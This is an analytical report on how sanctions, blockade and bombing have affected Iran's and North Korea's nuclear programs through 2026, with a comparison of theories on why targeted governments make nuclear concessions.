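Uranium at 60 percent is very close to weapons grade, because a plant that has enriched it that far has already removed more than 99 percent of the atoms it must remove to reach 90 percent. The May 2025 stock was enough for nine weapons if enriched further, by the IAEA's yardstick of roughly 42 kilograms per weapon. Iran added another 32 kilograms in the four weeks before Israel began bombing on June 13, a rate of about one more weapon's worth every five weeks.

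Hardship was not enough to restrain Iran's nuclear program. Iran kept expanding it in 2020, when oil income was at its lowest, and expanded it further as the income returned. Supporters of the policy argue that it needed more time and that President Biden enforced it too loosely after 2021. They may be right, but the stricter period lasted more than two years and brought no new talks on a nuclear deal.

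Events other than sanctions also pushed Iran toward 60 percent enrichment. Its parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020, and Iran moved to 60 percent within days of an explosion at the Natanz plant. The US withdrawal from the deal probably mattered more than either event, because it took away most of what Iran had received for keeping to the limits. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again, which Biden could not give.

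### Snapback and the dispute over it

Britain, France and Germany still belonged to the deal, so they could use snapback until it expired on October 18, 2025. The United States had tried to use it in 2020, but nearly every other member of the Security Council held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. In July 2025, a few weeks after the Israeli and American bombing, the three European governments offered to delay snapback if Iran resumed talks with the United States, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its highly enriched uranium, but Iran refused.

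The Europeans notified the Council on August 28. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed in the Council on September 19, and another attempt failed later that month. The UN Secretariat considers the old sanctions to have been back in force since September 27, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

Russia, China and Iran call the snapback void. The Secretary-General's report, *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (United Nations, 2025), summarizes their letters, which argue that the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal and so could not invoke it against Iran. Russia also argues that the Europeans skipped the deal's dispute procedure. The Europeans say they started that procedure in January 2020, while Russia says the parties never agreed that it had begun. If the snapback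 was invalid, Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and the Council has no further role in dealing with Iran's program.

The European reading fits the text better. The resolution requires only that a party notify the Council of what it believes is a significant violation, and Iran's stockpile was by then nearly 50 times the limit. The complaint about European conduct is partly fair, since Europe had delivered very little of the trade that Iran expected, but the resolution does not make delivering that trade a condition for notifying the Council.

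Winning the legal argument has not helped the Europeans much. Snapback got around the Russian and Chinese vetoes, but the committee that is supposed to oversee the sanctions works by consensus. In June 2026 the Council had to vote just to hold a meeting on the subject, which it approved 11 to 2 with two abstentions. The American representative complained that two members were blocking the committee's regular report. That September the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Council for breaking its nuclear obligations. The National reported that the committee still had no chair or panel of experts a day later. Russia's envoy said that Moscow would not allow sanctions on Iran "under any circumstances."

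The economic effect of the dispute is probably small. The EU restored its own oil and banking sanctions at the end of September 2025, and American sanctions never depended on the UN Security Council. The old UN resolutions did not ban purchases of Iranian oil, so China could have obeyed them and kept buying. They mainly served to bar sales of heavy weapons and of nuclear and missile parts, and Russia and China, two of the countries best able to supply these, now say that no such ban exists.

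### War, blockade and a short truce

The United States and Iran held three rounds of nuclear talks in early 2026, with Oman as mediator. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) reports that on February 26 Iran offered to stop enriching uranium for several years, then resume at up to 20 percent to fuel planned research reactors. Iran also offered not to stockpile enriched gas and to dilute the uranium it had enriched to 60 percent. The United States wanted Iran to end all enrichment, dismantle its enrichment plants and send its enriched gas out of the country. Davenport considers Iran's offer too loose as it stood, but unlikely to have been its final position.

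Two days later the United States and Israel attacked, killing Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports no indication that Iran had restarted its most sensitive nuclear work after the 2025 bombing. Iran responded to the attack by restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. As oil prices soared, Trump relaxed the sanctions on Iranian oil to keep more of it on the market. Iran exported nearly as much oil as before the war and earned more from it.

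A ceasefire began on April 8, but talks in Islamabad failed that weekend, and on April 13 the US Navy began stopping ships on their way to or from Iranian ports. Under sanctions, a Chinese refiner can still decide that a cargo is worth the risk. A blockade removes that choice by physically stopping the tanker, which is why international law treats a blockade as an act of war.

The three kinds of pressure overlapped in 2026, but not completely, and this makes it possible to tell which of them cut the oil trade:

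| 2026 | American oil sanctions | Blockade | Bombing of Iran | Iran's oil exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | relaxed | no | yes | nearly 1.9 million barrels a day |
| May | enforced more tightly | yes | no (ceasefire) | 209,000 barrels a day |
| September and October | tightened further | yes | threatened | no crude loaded onto tankers |

Exports in May were 89 percent below the March level. By elimination, the main cause was the blockade. Bombing can't explain the fall, because exports held up during the bombing and collapsed during the ceasefire. Exports had been about as high before the war, when sanctions were fully in force, so relaxing the sanctions in March had made little difference to the volume, and tighter sanctions are not a good explanation for the fall either. Kpler, another tracking firm, put the May figure slightly higher, at 260,000 barrels a day, and called it the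 lowest since 2019–2020. Sanctions had therefore cut exports almost as deeply once before, but they took more than a year to do it, compared with about six weeks for the blockade, and the effect wore off.

Iran's income fell more slowly than its exports because it had a large stock of unsold oil in tankers. China still imported about 1.1 million barrels of Iranian oil a day in May, several times what Iran shipped that month. The amount of oil afloat fell from about 190 million barrels in late April to 147 million in early June.

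On June 17 Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum to end the war, and the United States lifted the blockade the next day. In July a UN official told the Security Council that, under the memorandum, Iran would dilute its enriched uranium inside the country under IAEA supervision and the two sides would discuss enrichment (United Nations, *Non-proliferation*, automatic transcript). They had 60 days to negotiate a full agreement.

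This was the closest the two governments came to a settlement, but it is weak evidence that the blockade worked. Iran had already offered to dilute its 60 percent uranium in February, before the war, and the memorandum also ended a closure of the strait that was hurting the United States and its partners. More than three months of war and blockade had gained the United States little that was new on the nuclear question.

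The truce lasted until July 8, when fighting resumed. France told the Council that Iran had broken the memorandum by continuing to attack ships. The blockade resumed on July 14, and by October 10 the US military said it had diverted 135 vessels since that date.

### Operation Economic Outcast

On August 24, the U.S. Treasury launched a sanctions campaign in addition to the blockade. It widened the list of people and industries at risk of sanctions and announced that officials would give governments around the world deadlines to shut down Iranian business in their countries, and that the Treasury would act if they did not. It also suspended licenses that had allowed some remittances to Iran, and it warned shipping companies about giving in to Iranian demands in the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran had been charging some ships up to $2 million for passage.

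Iran had hardly any seaborne oil trade left for the campaign to stop. Five days before it began, Iran's central bank governor, Abdolnaser Hemmati, said oil exports had effectively ceased. The campaign's own effects are easier to see in banking. At the end of November, Bank Sepah International, the London arm of an Iranian bank, collapsed after 25 years in business. Gornall (2026), in *Will ever-tightening economic squeeze force Iran to make concessions?*, attributes the collapse to the tightening sanctions. The US military and the Treasury also reported freezing about $350 million in Iranian cryptocurrency.

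These measures could matter more if the blockade ends. A navy can withdraw quickly, but foreign banks that have dropped Iranian customers would probably stay away for years, as they did after 2016, even if a new deal promised Iran sanctions relief.

### The economy at the end of 2026

Iran loaded no crude onto tankers in September or October, according to gCaptain's *Iran Oil Exports Near Zero But Peace Deal Not Likely, FGE Says* (2026). Ma (2026) reports in *Iran admits the U.S. blockade is 'more hostile, more vicious'* that by early December the country had almost run out of the oil it already had at sea. Inflation was near 90 percent, up from about 70 percent in September, and a dollar cost 3 million rials. Pezeshkian said on television, "We have no money," and the government had cut subsidies for food, fuel and electricity and left some state workers and pensioners unpaid.

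The Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, expects Iran's economy to shrink by 9 percent (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Report casts doubt on US economic pressure forcing Iranian concessions*). The IMF forecasts a 7.6 percent contraction in 2026 (IranOilGas Network, *IMF projects 7.6% contraction in Iran’s economy in 2026*). Either would be worse than the first year of the 2012 oil sanctions, when output fell by almost 6 percent.

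Sanctions did not cause all of this. Bombing destroyed property, the blockade removed the oil income, and Iran's own economic policies had been driving inflation for years. The exchange rate gives a rough idea of the timing. A dollar cost around 60,000 rials on the open market in May 2018 and about 1.4 million at the end of 2025, when the currency's fall set off large protests. The rial has since lost roughly half its remaining value. Most of its collapse therefore came before the war and blockade of 2026, under sanctions and bad policy, though the bombing of June 2025 added to it.

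Iran has lost most of its oil income, but probably not all of it, because some energy exports still get past the US blockade. Tankers have smuggled liquefied petroleum gas and jet fuel past the navy, according to Arab News' *Iran ships some LPG, jet fuel despite US blockade, data shows* (2026). EconoTimes' *Iran Moves an Estimated 180 Energy Cargoes Around U.S. Blockade* (2026) puts the income from cargoes that took land and sea routes around the blockade at about $1 billion in recent months. Fereidun Fesharaki of the consultancy FGE NexantECA estimated in November that 200,000 to 300,000 barrels a day were reaching the market through Iraq. At an assumed price of $80 a barrel, the middle of that range would be worth about $600 million a month, compared with about $4.6 billion for March's exports.

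### The uranium and the terms for talks

Economic pressure has no direct effect on the enriched uranium Iran already has. The material needs no imports, costs little to keep and decays too slowly to matter. The IAEA has lost track of this stockpile and of Iran's centrifuge production, and it told the Council in 2026 that it could not restore the missing knowledge. Davenport judged that the stockpile was probably intact when the war began, but hard to reach because the 2025 bombing had blocked access to it.

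In March 2026 the American intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had not tried to rebuild it. If she is right, the strikes stopped enrichment after seven years of sanctions had failed to. Sanctions on parts may now slow rebuilding, but no one can measure that effect unless Iran tries to rebuild.

Iran still refuses to hand over the uranium or to give up enrichment for good. Before the war, American negotiators offered Iran free fuel for its research reactors if it stopped enriching. The Iranians called this an assault on their dignity, according to the envoy Steve Witkoff. Davenport thinks they also had little reason to trust the offer, since Trump had left the 2015 deal while Iran was complying and had joined Israel's strikes in June 2025 during talks.

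The American terms have moved at least as much as the Iranian ones. In February the United States demanded no enrichment. In Islamabad in April it reportedly asked Iran to halt enrichment for 20 years, surrender all fissile material and stop supporting its armed allies. In June it agreed to dilution inside Iran and left enrichment for later talks. These changes would be surprising if pressure were wearing down only Iran, though they do not amount to an American surrender, since the memorandum postponed the hardest question.

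Iran's conditions go beyond the nuclear program. In April it refused to reopen the strait unless the United States lifted the blockade, and by June it also wanted recognition of its security and economic interests in the Gulf. In November Fesharaki said that Iran was making demands the White House could not accept, and that the two sides were further apart than before the June memorandum. In early December Trump was not seeking talks either, and said the blockade would get Iran to negotiate.

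### Who can hold out longer

CIA director John Ratcliffe said on December 5 that Iran would sell its last oil from outside the blockade by the end of the month and would eventually "run out of rope." Hafezi (2026), in *Battered by war, Iran’s rulers wary of more economic pain and unrest*, reported that in August Iran's rulers feared more hardship could bring back unrest and weaken their legitimacy. Attacks on ships, their main means of retaliation, have also lost some of their force. gCaptain's *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November* (2026) puts Gulf oil exports at more than 80 percent of the prewar level despite a second month of intense attacks, and American fuel prices have eased.

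Those who think Iran can outlast the United States point to politics more than to economics. Boot argued in April that a dictatorship used to sanctions and willing to crush protests could bear more pain than a democracy with an election coming. Trump's party then lost both houses of Congress in November. Democratic senators want to cut off money for the war unless Congress authorizes it, and some Republicans are discussing limits on new offensives. Iran still has thousands of missiles and drones. Al-Monitor's *Can Iran’s economic buffers withstand new US sanctions?* (2026) reports that Hemmati dismissed American talk of economic collapse as psychological warfare, as a central bank governor would be expected to do.

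Both sides could be right about the economy and still disagree about what Iran will do, because the decision also depends on how long its leaders expect the blockade to last and whether they think the United States would honor a deal. Suppose the blockade costs them $4 billion a month, and they value keeping the uranium and enrichment at $50 billion. If they expect Congress to force an end to the blockade in six months, waiting costs $24 billion, so they wait. If they expect it to last two years, waiting costs $96 billion and a deal looks better. But if they also think there is only a 50 percent chance that the United States would honor the deal, settling saves them an expected $48 billion, which is less than the $50 billion they would give up, so they wait.

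These numbers are invented, but they suggest why more hardship may not be enough. Threats and warships can persuade Iran that the blockade will last, but not that relief would last. The US withdrawal in 2018 and the attacks during talks in 2025 and 2026 gave Iran reason to doubt that it would. The United States would probably gain more from a credible promise of relief than from another round of sanctions, but it has little credibility in Tehran.

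The forecasts of economic distress have mostly come true, but Iran has not surrendered as forecast. Fesharaki predicted in early November that Iran would be "starving" for money by the end of the month. It did run desperately short, but it made no major concession. It is too early to say that it never will, because the present blockade is less than five months old and until December Iran could live partly on oil it had shipped before the blockade began. Its leaders will face their first full month without that income in January 2027, when a more hostile Congress takes office.

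## Evasion and great-power protection: North Korea

Iran's leaders are holding out against a blockade without having built a nuclear bomb. North Korea had already tested one before the Security Council restricted its ordinary trade, and it now has dozens. It kept building them under some of the broadest UN sanctions since those on Iraq, while China kept the North Korean economy going and, from 2023, Russia bought North Korean ammunition.

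North Korea made its biggest nuclear concession in October 1994, twelve years before the UN first imposed sanctions on it. It had run a plutonium reactor at Yongbyon since 1986. When the United States prepared to seek sanctions in June 1994, North Korea said it would treat them as a declaration of war. Four months later, it agreed to freeze the reactor and two larger ones under construction in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Reardon finds that threats and sanctions led North Korea to escalate, while inducements secured the freeze and earlier inspections. Threats may still have helped, since the Pentagon had drawn up plans to bomb Yongbyon.

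The deal broke down in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it never finished the two larger reactors, which could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

### Six nuclear tests and the UN response

The Council adopted eleven resolutions against the weapons programs between 2006 and 2017, nearly all in response to a nuclear test or a rocket launch. The table draws partly on the *2018 Defense White Paper* of South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, which pairs resolutions with tests. The table omits a June 2017 resolution that only added names to the blacklist.

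| Resolution | What prompted it | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1695, July 2006 | Missile launches, July 5 | Call to withhold missile and weapons goods |
| 1718, October 2006 | First nuclear test, October 9 | Ban on heavy weapons, weapons-program parts and luxury goods; asset freezes |
| 1874, June 2009 | Second nuclear test, May 25 | Near-total arms embargo; limits on financial services; expert panel |
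| 2087, January 2013 | Satellite launch, December 2012 | More names on the blacklist |
| 2094, March 2013 | Third nuclear test, February 12 | Limits on banking and cash shipments |
| 2270, March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test, January 6 | Inspection of all cargo; ban on gold and some other minerals; partial ban on coal and iron |
| 2321, November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test, September 9 | Cap on coal exports; ban on copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
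| 2371, August 2017 | First two intercontinental missile tests, July | Full ban on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports |
| 2375, September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test, September 3 | Ban on textile exports and new work permits abroad; cap on refined fuel |
| 2397, December 2017 | Third intercontinental missile test, late November | Fuel cap cut by 75 percent; workers abroad to return home; ban on imports of machinery and vehicles |

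For the first ten years, the sanctions targeted weapons parts and luxuries for the elite and left most trade alone. The economist Marcus Noland found in 2009 that the first round had no perceptible effect on North Korea's trade with China and South Korea, its two largest partners. The UN Security Council did not ban coal, the country's most valuable export, until August 2017. By then North Korea had tested five nuclear devices and a missile that could probably reach part of the United States.

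The sanctions that could seriously hurt North Korea's economy came too late to stop the country from acquiring a nuclear weapon. At most, they could make it stop expanding its arsenal or give the arsenal up.

The Council also did not cut off all fuel. Steptoe's *United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, 2375*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the September 2017 resolution avoided steps likely to cause an immediate crisis on the peninsula. That December the Council lowered the cap on refined fuel to 500,000 barrels a year but let crude oil supplies continue at the existing level (United Nations, *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2017). North Korea had imported 4.5 million barrels of refined fuel in 2016, according to Inquirer News' *UN Security Council imposes new sanctions on North Korea*, so the cap would have cut its legal supply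 by nearly 90 percent.

### Lost exports and a growing arsenal

China enforced the 2017 sanctions seriously at first. North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than 90 percent, from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $240 million in 2018, according to South Korea's trade promotion agency. South Korea's central bank estimates that the economy shrank by 3.5 percent in 2017 and 4.1 percent in 2018. North Korea publishes almost no economic statistics, so these figures come from its trading partners' records and from South Korean intelligence.

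The arsenal kept growing. SIPRI put it at 10 to 20 warheads in January 2018, compared with about 60 now. Other recent figures range from 57 to 150. President Trump gave the lower figure in August 2026, according to *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (The Korea Times, 2026). The higher figure is a South Korean think tank's high estimate, reported in *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025).

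The estimates differ so much mainly because nobody outside the country knows how much uranium it enriches. Enrichment plants operate at Yongbyon and at Kangson, near Pyongyang, and American military intelligence thinks North Korea is building another at Yongbyon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs*.

The program survived the loss of exports partly because it is fairly cheap. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons put North Korea's nuclear spending at $856 million in 2023. That is a rough guess, but it would be about 3 percent of a national income of some $30 billion. A government that puts the program first can keep spending that much even if the economy shrinks by a tenth.

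The government also has to be able to make other people bear the loss. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland, who have studied the North Korean economy for decades, estimate that the famine of the 1990s killed 600,000 to a million people. They found that when food aid arrived, the government cut its commercial food imports, which freed foreign currency for other uses. In *Hard Target* (2017), they argue that this makes such a government a poor candidate for sanctions.

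North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 to keep out COVID-19, and its recorded trade fell from $3.2 billion in 2019 to less than $900 million in 2020 and about $700 million in 2021. The government had cut its own trade more deeply than the UN sanctions had. In 2022 it launched a record number of missiles. Since the leadership accepted this loss to keep out a virus, it would probably accept a similar one to keep its nuclear weapons.

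North Korea also makes much of what the program needs. It mines its own uranium and built the Yongbyon reactor itself. A. Q. Khan's network supplied sample centrifuges, and in 2010 North Korean officials showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. Some of their parts and materials must have come from abroad. The missile program relied on imports for longer. North Korea displayed several of its early long-range missiles on heavy trucks from China before it produced its own trucks.

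China could damage North Korea's economy far more than the Security Council's sanctions have. It accounts for more than 90 percent of North Korea's recorded trade and supplies crude oil through a pipeline that has kept running under sanctions. Chinese leaders dislike the nuclear tests, but a North Korean collapse could send refugees into China and bring American troops closer to its border. Haggard and Noland see this as a basic limit on the sanctions. China supported sanctions when it wanted to punish North Korea or head off an American attack, but not to the point of endangering the government in Pyongyang.

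### How buyers adapted

*Stopping North Korea, Inc.* (2016), by John Park and Jim Walsh, found that sanctions had in some ways improved North Korea's purchasing. Park and Walsh interviewed defectors who had worked for the state trading companies that buy goods for the government and military. As sanctions tightened, these companies moved more of their staff into China and relied more on private Chinese middlemen. They also paid higher commissions to make up for the greater risk, and this attracted more capable brokers.

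A made-up example shows why this can happen. Suppose a machine tool costs $100,000 and a broker has a 5 percent chance of being caught and losing a business worth $1 million. The broker needs a commission of at least $50,000 to cover the expected loss. If better enforcement doubles the chance of being caught, the minimum commission rises to $100,000 and the machine costs the buyer $200,000 instead of $150,000. A furniture factory would probably give up, but a weapons program that needs 200 such machines would pay the extra $10 million, which is a little over 1 percent of what North Korea may spend on its nuclear forces in a year.

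This limits what enforcement against individual brokers can achieve unless the risk to them becomes very high. Park and Walsh therefore recommended working with the Chinese authorities, who could raise that risk far more than foreign governments, for instance by including these brokers in China's anti-corruption campaign. Their evidence comes from a small group of defectors and predates the toughest sanctions. It explains purchases of parts better than it explains the loss of coal and textile income after 2017, partly because a crate of electronics is much easier to hide than a shipload of coal.

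### The offer at Hanoi

The best evidence that the sanctions hurt is that Kim Jong Un, when he met President Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, asked for relief from five of the eleven UN resolutions, the main ones adopted in 2016 and 2017. His foreign minister, Ri Yong-ho, said that North Korea was asking to lift only the parts that harmed the civilian economy and people's livelihoods. Those parts covered nearly everything of economic value, including coal, textiles, seafood, fuel and labor. The arms embargo and the older bans on weapons parts would have stayed in place.

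In return, Kim offered to dismantle the plutonium and uranium production facilities at Yongbyon permanently, with American experts present. Ri said North Korea had also offered a written promise to end nuclear and long-range missile tests. It would have kept its existing warheads and missiles, and any enrichment plants elsewhere.

American officials valued the sanctions relief at billions of dollars and thought Yongbyon was too little in return. Trump said the United States knew about another major site, and he wanted that included. He also gave Kim a paper that called for North Korea to hand over its nuclear weapons and bomb fuel. John Bolton, by then Trump's national security adviser, had publicly cited Libya's disarmament as a model, which was unlikely to reassure Kim after Gaddafi's death. According to Bolton's memoir, Trump suggested that Kim ask for only a partial reduction in sanctions,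 but Kim did not take this up. The talks ended early without an agreement.

Kim's priorities are hard to explain if the sanctions didn't matter to him, but Ri said that security guarantees were more important to North Korea, and that it had asked for sanctions relief because it thought military concessions would be harder for Washington. Kim had also declared his nuclear force complete in November 2017, so he may have come to negotiate because he felt secure enough, with or without sanctions.

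The sanctions probably made Kim willing to give up part of his capacity to make more weapons, but nothing suggests that he would have traded the weapons themselves. Yongbyon was a large part of that capacity, since it was his only known source of plutonium. A smaller exchange, like the 2013 interim deal with Iran, might have closed part of the site in return for a limited and reversible increase in exports. American officials who wanted full disarmament would have seen this as giving up their leverage for too little, but North Korea has since expanded Yongbyon and obtained much of the relief without a deal.

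That offer is probably no longer available. Yi (2026), in *Chances of Trump-Kim meeting at APEC grow slim*, cites a South Korean analyst who thinks Pyongyang is still distrustful because of the failure in Hanoi. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, September 2, 2026* (2026) concludes that North Korea will no longer discuss its weapons in exchange for smaller military exercises and temporary sanctions relief.

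### Income from theft, labor and war

By 2025 North Korea had found other income about as large as the export revenue it had lost. The figures below are estimates by a UN expert panel, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (a group of eleven governments), and, for arms sales, the researcher Olena Guseinova. Some of the estimates overlap, so adding the rows together would count some income twice.

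| Source of income | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency theft | $1.2 billion in 2024; $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025 (monitoring team) |
| Remote technology work | $250 million to $600 million a year (UN panel) |
| Workers sent abroad | $450 million to $800 million in 2025 (monitoring team) |
| Arms sales to Russia | $1.7 billion to $5.5 billion in total by autumn 2024 (Guseinova) |

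Cryptocurrency theft is North Korea's largest regular source of income, though the amount varies a lot. The February 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, which the FBI attributed to North Korea, brought in about $1.5 billion. Nobody knows how much North Korea loses in turning stolen coins into usable money. North Korean technology workers also get remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities, and some in China and Russia may earn up to $10,000 a month.

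The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans work in at least 17 countries. Resolution 2397 required countries to send all North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. China hosts 20,000 to 70,000 of them and Russia 15,000 to 30,000, some on student visas and some in factories that make military drones. The North Korean government takes 80 to 90 percent of their wages.

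The wide ranges show how little the team can observe. Its income estimate also looks high for ordinary laborers. The average worker in Russia earns about $7,500 a year, and at that rate 35,600 workers would earn $267 million, far less than the team's lower estimate of $450 million. Better-paid technology workers may account for the difference, in which case the labor figure includes some income already counted under remote work.

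The war in Ukraine gave North Korea a customer that UN sanctions could not deter. The monitoring team reported in 2025 that North Korea had sent Russia as many as nine million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024, along with at least 100 ballistic missiles. North Korea also sent more than 11,000 soldiers. Russia paid at least partly in goods, including air defense equipment and more than a million barrels of refined oil in 2024, more than twice the UN's annual limit. These goods may be worth more to North Korea than cash, since many companies still refuse to sell it such goods.

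North Korea earned roughly $2.1 billion to $2.5 billion from theft and labor alone in 2025, not counting any theft in the last three months. Its annual recorded exports had fallen by about $2.6 billion between 2016 and 2018. Some of that export revenue went to running textile mills and coal mines and employing their workers, whereas most of the new money goes straight to the state. The sanctions may therefore have left the government with about as much foreign currency as before, and many ordinary North Koreans with less work.

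### The vetoes and the end of the UN panel

Every UN sanctions resolution on North Korea from 2006 to 2017 passed unanimously. In March 2022 North Korea resumed its intercontinental missile tests, and in May the United States proposed a resolution to lower the limits on North Korea's fuel imports. Thirteen Security Council members voted in favor, but China and Russia vetoed it. They argued that more sanctions would not help and that the United States had offered North Korea nothing for its pause in testing. The argument about the pause has some merit, since North Korea received no relief from UN sanctions after it stopped long-range tests in 2018.

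On March 28, 2024, Russia alone vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had investigated sanctions violations since 2009, while China abstained. Russia said it wanted an end date for the sanctions and that the panel had become a tool of Western governments. The panel had also been investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia, which is a simpler explanation for the veto. The panel closed at the end of April.

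The sanctions have no end date and still bind every UN member. The Council's committee on North Korea still exists, and in November 2026 it updated one entry on its blacklist, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). It has been more active lately than the committee on Iran, but it needs Russian and Chinese consent for anything important.

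The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to replace the UN panel. It relies on public sources and information from those governments. The panel had a Security Council mandate and included Chinese and Russian experts, so when it did agree on a finding, Beijing and Moscow found it harder to dismiss. The new team can publish without their approval, and it gave 35 countries advance notice of its findings on North Korean labor abroad. But it has no UN authority to demand answers from those countries, and China and Russia, where most of the workers are, do not take part.

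The team's reports do lead to some action. In October 2026 its member governments and the EU issued a joint statement welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cybercrime and overseas workers. North Korea called the statement a "strategic failure," according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

Coal exports have reportedly recovered since the panel closed. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that a South Korean human rights group and the British research group Data Desk counted 3,756 large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports in 2025, up from 783 in 2019. Sanctioned ships also made up to 25 visits to foreign ports in 2025, up from four. South Korean intelligence estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tons of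 coal in 2025, some of it probably with papers that listed Russia as its origin.

The study shows that North Korean ports have become much busier, but it doesn't show that the panel's closure is the reason. Its count includes ships carrying legal goods, and total trade has grown since the pandemic. The UN panel reported coal exports of 3.7 million tons in the first eight months of 2019, more than twice the South Korean figure for all of 2025. The human rights group calls the South Korean figure a bare minimum, so real exports may be far higher. But before the sanctions, China alone bought about 22 million tons a year. The ban still seems to cost North Korea most of its old coal income, even though two permanent members of the Council do little to enforce it.

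Russia no longer supports the aim of the sanctions either. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said in 2024 that North Korean denuclearization was "off the table," and he defended the country's nuclear weapons again in July 2026 (NPR, *South Korea ditches 'denuclearization-first' strategy. What will Pyongyang do next?*, 2026). China has been less blunt, but it no longer penalizes North Korea much for its weapons. In November 2026, Kim toured his nuclear facilities and called for more nuclear weapons, ignoring an offer from Trump to meet (PBS News, *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*, 2026). Six days later, he was in China on his first state visit there (O'Carroll, *In China, Kim Jong Un showed he can strengthen ties*, 2026). By then, work had started on a large new building beside the main reactor at Yongbyon, which Zwirko links to Kim's call for more nuclear material (*North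 Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex*, 2026).

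## What distinguished governments that gave way

North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite heavier sanctions than South Africa faced when it dismantled its own, so the severity of sanctions alone can't explain why some governments give way. Researchers have proposed other explanations, including who profits from foreign trade and whether leaders expect an attack. These are hard to test because few governments have faced pressure to end an existing nuclear program.

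*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) counts 34 countries that explored or sought nuclear weapons. Other governments threatened 14 of them with sanctions or force, in 21 separate attempts. Fifteen of those attempts (71 percent) won some nuclear concession, about twice the usual success rate for threats between states. Miller, by contrast, found that American sanctions against programs under way worked in three of 22 cases.

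Most of the gap comes from different definitions. Pauly includes threats of force and counts any concession, however partial or brief. Five of the 15 concessions did not last, including South Africa's abandoned test in 1977 and Iran's limits on its nuclear program from 2015 to 2018. The count also includes South Africa's dismantling of its nuclear weapons, which Pauly attributes mainly to the end of apartheid.

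### Trade and the people who profit from it

Dependence on the sender's trade gives the sender something to withhold, but it does not determine how the target's leaders will respond. South Africa needed Western loans and markets, while North Korea needed neither. Iran fits this pattern less well, because it accepted limits on its program after losing oil exports after 2012 but expanded the program when it lost an even larger share of them after 2018.

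The political scientist Etel Solingen looks at who inside the country bears the loss from sanctions. In her theory, leaders whose supporters profit from foreign trade and investment have much to lose and little reason to build a bomb that would provoke sanctions. Leaders who rely on the military, state industries and protected businesses have less to lose and may even gain, since an embargo removes foreign competition and makes smuggling profitable. In the edited volume *Sanctions, Statecraft, and Nuclear Proliferation*, Solingen (2012) applies this approach to sanctions and rewards. Reardon similarly argues that both work when they strengthen the factions that favor complying.

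Libya fits the theory well, since Gaddafi sided with the officials who wanted foreign investment and gave up his program five years later. The election of Hassan Rouhani two years before the Iran deal also fits. But Rouhani was still president when Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. A government that wants open markets has a reason to bargain, but it also needs other governments to lift their sanctions.

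### Allies, adversaries and the size of the coalition

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that both sides think about their next dispute. A government that expects more conflict with the country sanctioning it worries that a concession now will weaken it later or encourage new demands. An ally has less reason to worry and concedes more readily. The paradox is that countries are most willing to sanction their adversaries, even though sanctions work worst against them.

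Pauly's list broadly supports this. Of the ten concessions that lasted, three came from American partners (West Germany, Taiwan and South Korea) and three from former Soviet republics that had inherited nuclear weapons. Only Iraq and Libya were long-standing American adversaries. Reardon likewise found that sanctions worked against South Korea but led to escalation by North Korea and Libya. However, allies also have American protection, which adversaries lack, so the pattern doesn't show that expectations of conflict are the cause. Drezner's theory also doesn't explain why Iran accepted limits in 2015, when it and the United States still expected to be enemies.

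A broad coalition probably helps senders inflict losses more than it helps them end a dispute. It leaves the target fewer places to trade, but North Korea kept its program even though the Security Council was unanimous against it from 2006 to 2017, while Libya gave up its program after the UN had suspended its sanctions. Pauly notes that a larger coalition can also make a settlement harder, because any member that wants more may continue the punishment after the others have agreed to stop.

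### How close the program is to a weapon

A nearly finished program should be harder to bargain away, because the government has already put in most of the money and effort and will soon get the benefit. Mattiacci and Jones modeled how countries move between seeking, acquiring and giving up nuclear weapons, and found that countries with more nuclear capability are more likely to seek and acquire them.

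Among the five countries, how close a government was to having a bomb was a poor predictor of whether it gave way. South Africa gave up six finished bombs. Iran accepted limits when it was two to three months from having enough material for one bomb, and abandoned them when it was about a year away. Whether a country has tested a nuclear weapon may matter more, since no country that has tested one has ever given up its arsenal. South Africa had not tested one, and neither had Belarus, Kazakhstan or Ukraine as independent states.

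### Statistical studies

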